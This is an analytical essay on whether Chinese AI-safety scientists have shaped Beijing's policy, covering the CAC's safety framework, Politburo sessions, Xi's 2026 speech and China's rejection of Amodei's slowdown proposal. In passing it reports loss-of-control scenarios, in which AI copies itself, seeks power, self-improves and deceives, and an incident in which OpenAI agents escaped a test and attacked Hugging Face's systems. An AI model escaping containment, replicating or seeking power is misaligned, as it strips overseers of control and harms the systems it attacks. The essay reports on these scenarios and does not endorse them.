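In April 2025, about two months after the association's launch in Paris, the Politburo held its second study session on AI. The official summary contained a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and a plan to build "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues thought such increasingly concrete language might mean that the association's academics were gaining influence at home.

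The party has not named the people who wrote the summary, but the expert who led the session was Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist. Neither he nor Gao Wen, who led the earlier session, is among the association's named leaders. Zheng seems to share some of the academics' fears. At WAIC that July, according to Concordia AI, he warned that people could lose control of AI if it began to improve itself repeatedly. It is not known whether he told the Politburo this, but the leadership evidently did not need the association's help to find a scientist with that concern.

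The plan resembles IDAIS's proposal in Venice seven months earlier, when Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng signed a call for authorities that could detect and respond to catastrophic AI risks. The association's Paris text also included early warning. But in July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, had told the Security Council that the world should "establish effective risk warning and response mechanisms" for AI. His wording is closer to the Politburo's than the scientists' is.

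The party's Third Plenum had already placed AI oversight in a passage on public safety, beside disaster relief and biosecurity. Officials in those fields routinely monitor, warn and respond, and they could also have applied this method to AI without advice from anybody at Tsinghua. The more distinctive parts of the Venice statement were model registration, independent audits and "safety cases", and Singer and colleagues reported nothing like them from the session.

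### The regulator's framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a better test because it is much more detailed and its main audience is probably Chinese. The association was launched between the first version, published on 9 September 2024, and the second, published on 15 September 2025.

Both versions came from the CAC's side of the government. According to the official announcement reproduced by Geopolitechs, the national computer emergency response centre brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write version 2.0, which then became a document of the national standards committee TC260. Sheehan and Singer found leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements (*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025). Some of the association's members may well have contributed, but they would have done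 so at the regulator's invitation.

The framework included the risk of losing control of AI before the association existed. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* summarises the scenario in version 1.0 of the framework. The drafters could not rule out that a future AI system might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

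Two of these steps are close to a red line against AI systems that copy themselves without approval or gain undue power, which all four academics had signed at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing six months earlier. This is the closest match between an expert proposal and a government text in any of the three cases. But the drafters could have taken the idea from elsewhere, because the British institute had announced in November 2023 that it would test whether models could copy themselves, and by 2024 the idea was common among safety researchers everywhere. The drafters must also have had other sources, since the Beijing red lines do not mention self-awareness.

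The drafters went further in version 2.0, writing that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence and then seek power. They added "preventing loss of control" to the governing principles and recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. To keep terrorists from learning about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI, they proposed excluding sensitive material on these subjects from training data.

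On that last measure, the regulator's experts were ahead of the scientists' public statements. In London in April 2026, seven months after version 2.0 appeared, Yao signed a recommendation to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of open models' training data. The regulator's experts may therefore have influenced the academics, or both may have read the same research.

Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is a member of the association, helped explain the new principle to the public in a commentary on the CAC's website. He called the change a "major leap", according to China Daily. He wrote that the aim had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping technology under human control, and that humanity's long-term survival was among the things at stake. The regulator is unlikely to have published this if it considered such talk alarmist. But Wang was interpreting a finished text,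 and his article does not show who put the principle there. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, which is not a member, also considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes.

The framework is not binding and covers nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer expected control of politically sensitive content to remain the main purpose of China's binding AI rules. Experts close to the state also disagree about how urgent loss of control is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk from artificial general intelligence but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term.

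Regulators went beyond guidance in May 2026, when the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that treats "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers have to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over decisions. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told CNA would be the first in the world.

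These measures impose duties, so they come closer to giving leverage over companies than anything in the association's own texts. Ten months earlier, the commitments issued under the association's name had dropped the mention of agents and the phrase "uncontrollable elements". The regulators had become more explicit about loss of control while the association had become vaguer about it, so it is hard to see the association as the source of the measures.

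Accidents probably explain some of the officials' later interest. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about models that get out of their test environments and attack real systems. She could have recognised this risk from the Hugging Face incident without the academics' advice. By 23 September Concordia AI was analysing a third version of the framework.

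### Xi's speech of July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened WAIC and said that, with AI advancing so fast, China and other countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech identified this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control over AI specifically. Xi had raised similar worries in January, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general.

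Nobody has published the names of the speech's drafters. Xue's institute advises the foreign ministry, which presumably helped prepare a speech to foreign guests, so he or his colleagues may have commented on a draft. The speech's wording gives some clues about where its ideas came from.

Xi called for laws and "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". The Politburo summary of April 2025 contains nearly the same list, so the speechwriters probably took it from the party's own texts. Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Version 2.0 of the regulator's framework had sorted risks into inherent, application and derivative types, and "secondary" and "derivative" translate the same Chinese term. The speechwriters evidently used the regulator's vocabulary.

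The strongest case for academic influence is Xi's demand to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xue's committee had used almost exactly these words in 2021, and as its chairman he probably had some say over them. But Xi's demand came five years later, the association did not exist for most of that time, and the idea is general enough for several people to have thought of it independently. The demand also does not require anyone to do anything in particular.

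DigiChina's contributor doubted that Xi meant the same thing as the academics. Safety researchers worry mostly about "alignment", the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Xi's reference to inherent risks could indicate growing concern that design flaws might make AI systems behave unpredictably, but neither the speech nor other official signals clearly showed that Chinese leaders fear misaligned AI. A leader who speaks of losing control may also be thinking of criminals, foreign spies or a public that the party can no longer manage.

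### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the leading AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly expressed support. American companies had rarely come so close to what Chinese and foreign scientists had asked for at IDAIS, and one might have expected a government influenced by Yao and Xue to welcome at least part of the proposal.

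Beijing rejected the essay within two days. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". CNA quoted a China Daily editorial that compared the three companies to a club that had written its rules before announcing the guest list, and argued that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

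The obvious reason for this anger was that Amodei's essay had also asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. No Chinese government would have welcomed these measures, however much it feared runaway AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power.

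The case is therefore weaker evidence against the academics than it first appears. A fairer test is whether Beijing rejected the proposal's chip controls but took up the question of pace. State media came close to doing so once or twice. Global Times warned that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control", and in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) its reporters accepted that there were legitimate safety concerns for the world to discuss. But they concluded that the executives' real motive was to keep their market dominance. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cited Chinese experts who thought that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to hold China back. None of these officials or newspapers offered a Chinese plan for slowing down.

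Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and the most powerful official to comment, was concerned with a different danger. He wrote the day after Amodei's essay that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security". He pointed to American models that could find weaknesses in Chinese infrastructure and to foreign spies who use AI to collect data. His essay was about 安全 in the sense of national security, and he called for China to strengthen its defences.

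China can slow AI companies down when it wants to. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and released some of them after the rules took effect that August. But those rules dealt mainly with political content. Since early 2026 the government has been pushing companies to use AI in every industry, which makes a pause over the risk of losing control of AI much less attractive than a pause over censorship was in 2023.

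### What the academics said about slowing down

CNA and KPBS quoted ministers, spokesmen, newspapers and outside analysts on Amodei's essay, but quoted none of the four academics. The academics' views on the subject have to be gathered from their earlier statements.

Zeng went furthest, signing the March 2023 pause letter. Yao has supported delaying the release of particular models where necessary, a narrower demand than slowing the whole field. He did so most recently in London in April 2026. In June 2025 he said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to "existential risks".

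Xue and Zeng took part in a public meeting on the existential risks of AI on Capitol Hill in Washington on 30 April 2026 (MIRI's collection dates the recording 29 April). Senator Bernie Sanders chaired the meeting. I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) describes the speakers as issuing a joint warning. Zeng told the meeting there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe.

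Xue's own answers, which the institute published, were more restrained and did not mention extinction or a pause. He said international efforts were falling short because the risks were uncertain, technology moved faster than governance, and rivalry between the main AI powers made cooperation difficult. He proposed that the United States and China work together on safety standards, safety technology and "protocols for emergencies". Five months later the two governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The channel matches his proposal on emergencies fairly closely, but the published accounts of the talks do not credit him, and many others had made similar proposals.

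When Sanders asked how China regulates AI, Xue called its approach "agile". He said regulators should act quickly even if their rules have holes, work with companies instead of playing "cat and mouse", and avoid heavy punishment where a nudge would do, unless there is clear danger to the public interest. This is much lighter than the compulsory registration and approval he had supported at IDAIS. He was describing his government's policy, but he seemed to approve of it, and he has advised that government for years. If Xue has influenced Chinese AI regulators, he may have made them more lenient in some respects as well as more alert to distant dangers.

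He also told Sanders that leading Chinese companies had "signed up" to updated safety commitments at WAIC in 2025. Those commitments carried the association's name but had no published list of signatures. Xue did not mention the association, and his institute introduced him and Zeng by their other titles.

In an interview published by the *People's Daily* in late July 2026, about two weeks after Xi's speech, Xue made the case to a Chinese audience. The newsletter Pekingnology translated the interview into English. He began by attributing China's optimism about AI partly to history. Europeans and Americans remember how painful earlier industrial revolutions were, he said, whereas the technologies were already mature when they reached China. But now that China was among the leaders, he said, it had to find the way forward itself.

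He divided the dangers into misuse, loss of control and wider effects on society, and called loss of control "the most concerning one". He said that misuse and loss of control had already begun to appear. He also said that governments would struggle to keep up because laws take time, but that society could not let the companies that develop large models decide its direction.

Near the end, Xue said that humanity "must retain ultimate control" over AI systems. He mentioned growing concern that the most advanced models "may already have entered a dangerous phase", and said that more and more people in the industry were asking whether to "hit the pause button". The interviewer, Yang Qiaochu, asked whether a pause could work. Xue did not answer yes or no, but said that AI might begin to improve itself without human engineers, in which case nobody could know how capable it would become, and that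 this stage "must be avoided".

The *People's Daily*, the party's own newspaper, printed this seven weeks before Beijing dismissed the American proposals. Chinese readers learned from a government adviser that a pause was a serious question, but Xue attributed the question to others and did not endorse it. He accompanied his warnings with praise for Xi's "vision and foresight" and for the party's habit of learning, and he presented WAICO as proof that China leads by action. He also said that no other country was as proactive in guiding AI, although in Washington he had admitted that China's system had "weaknesses and problems".

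Xue may have meant the praise, needed it to get the warning published, or both. It makes the warning easier for officials to accept, because Xue presents the danger as a reason for China to lead and not as a criticism of Chinese policy. But this approach gives officials no particular reason to change anything. The timing also suggests that Xi's speech made it easier for Xue to speak within China about loss of control, whatever Xue had contributed to the speech.

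### Influence or usefulness

Singer and colleagues see the academics' influence growing. They cite the firmer official language since 2025 and think the academics have made substantial progress in changing how people in China talk about AI safety. But they call the group a minority in a policy community devoted to development, and they attribute the state's backing mainly to its wish to take part in global discussions. They left open whether the academics could use the standing they gained in Paris to bring about changes at home. In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer, two of the four researchers behind the Carnegie studies, thought that Beijing might be starting to give "real weight" to what had been mostly symbolic talk about safety.

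Geopolitechs is more sceptical. It wrote in September 2025 that academics and well-known commentators were still debating AI governance intensely, but that much of this debate seemed to have little effect on policy. It said the government had become more cautious about new laws, and the CAC was exerting influence through TC260's technical documents. A harsher view is that Beijing tolerates the academics' warnings because people like Yao and Fu make China look like a responsible partner abroad, and that they can say almost anything to foreigners as long as they do not obstruct Chinese companies.

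The harsher version does not easily explain why officials put the same fears into documents meant for Chinese readers. Version 2.0 of the framework came out during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the UN the following week, and Xue's interview appeared in the party's main Chinese newspaper. Beijing would not need to do either to impress foreigners. The milder doubt, about the academics' influence on policy, is harder to dismiss. In all three cases, an earlier official text or a different group of experts could account for the wording, and the most demanding proposals from IDAIS have not appeared in any of them.

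The mandatory standard for AI agents may provide better evidence of the academics' influence. If the final version requires independent experts to examine and approve systems before release, it will include a mechanism that Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng all endorsed in Venice and that Chinese companies would probably rather avoid. A standard limited to logs, permissions and emergency stops would still make agents safer, but regulators could have arrived at it by studying what went wrong at Hugging Face.
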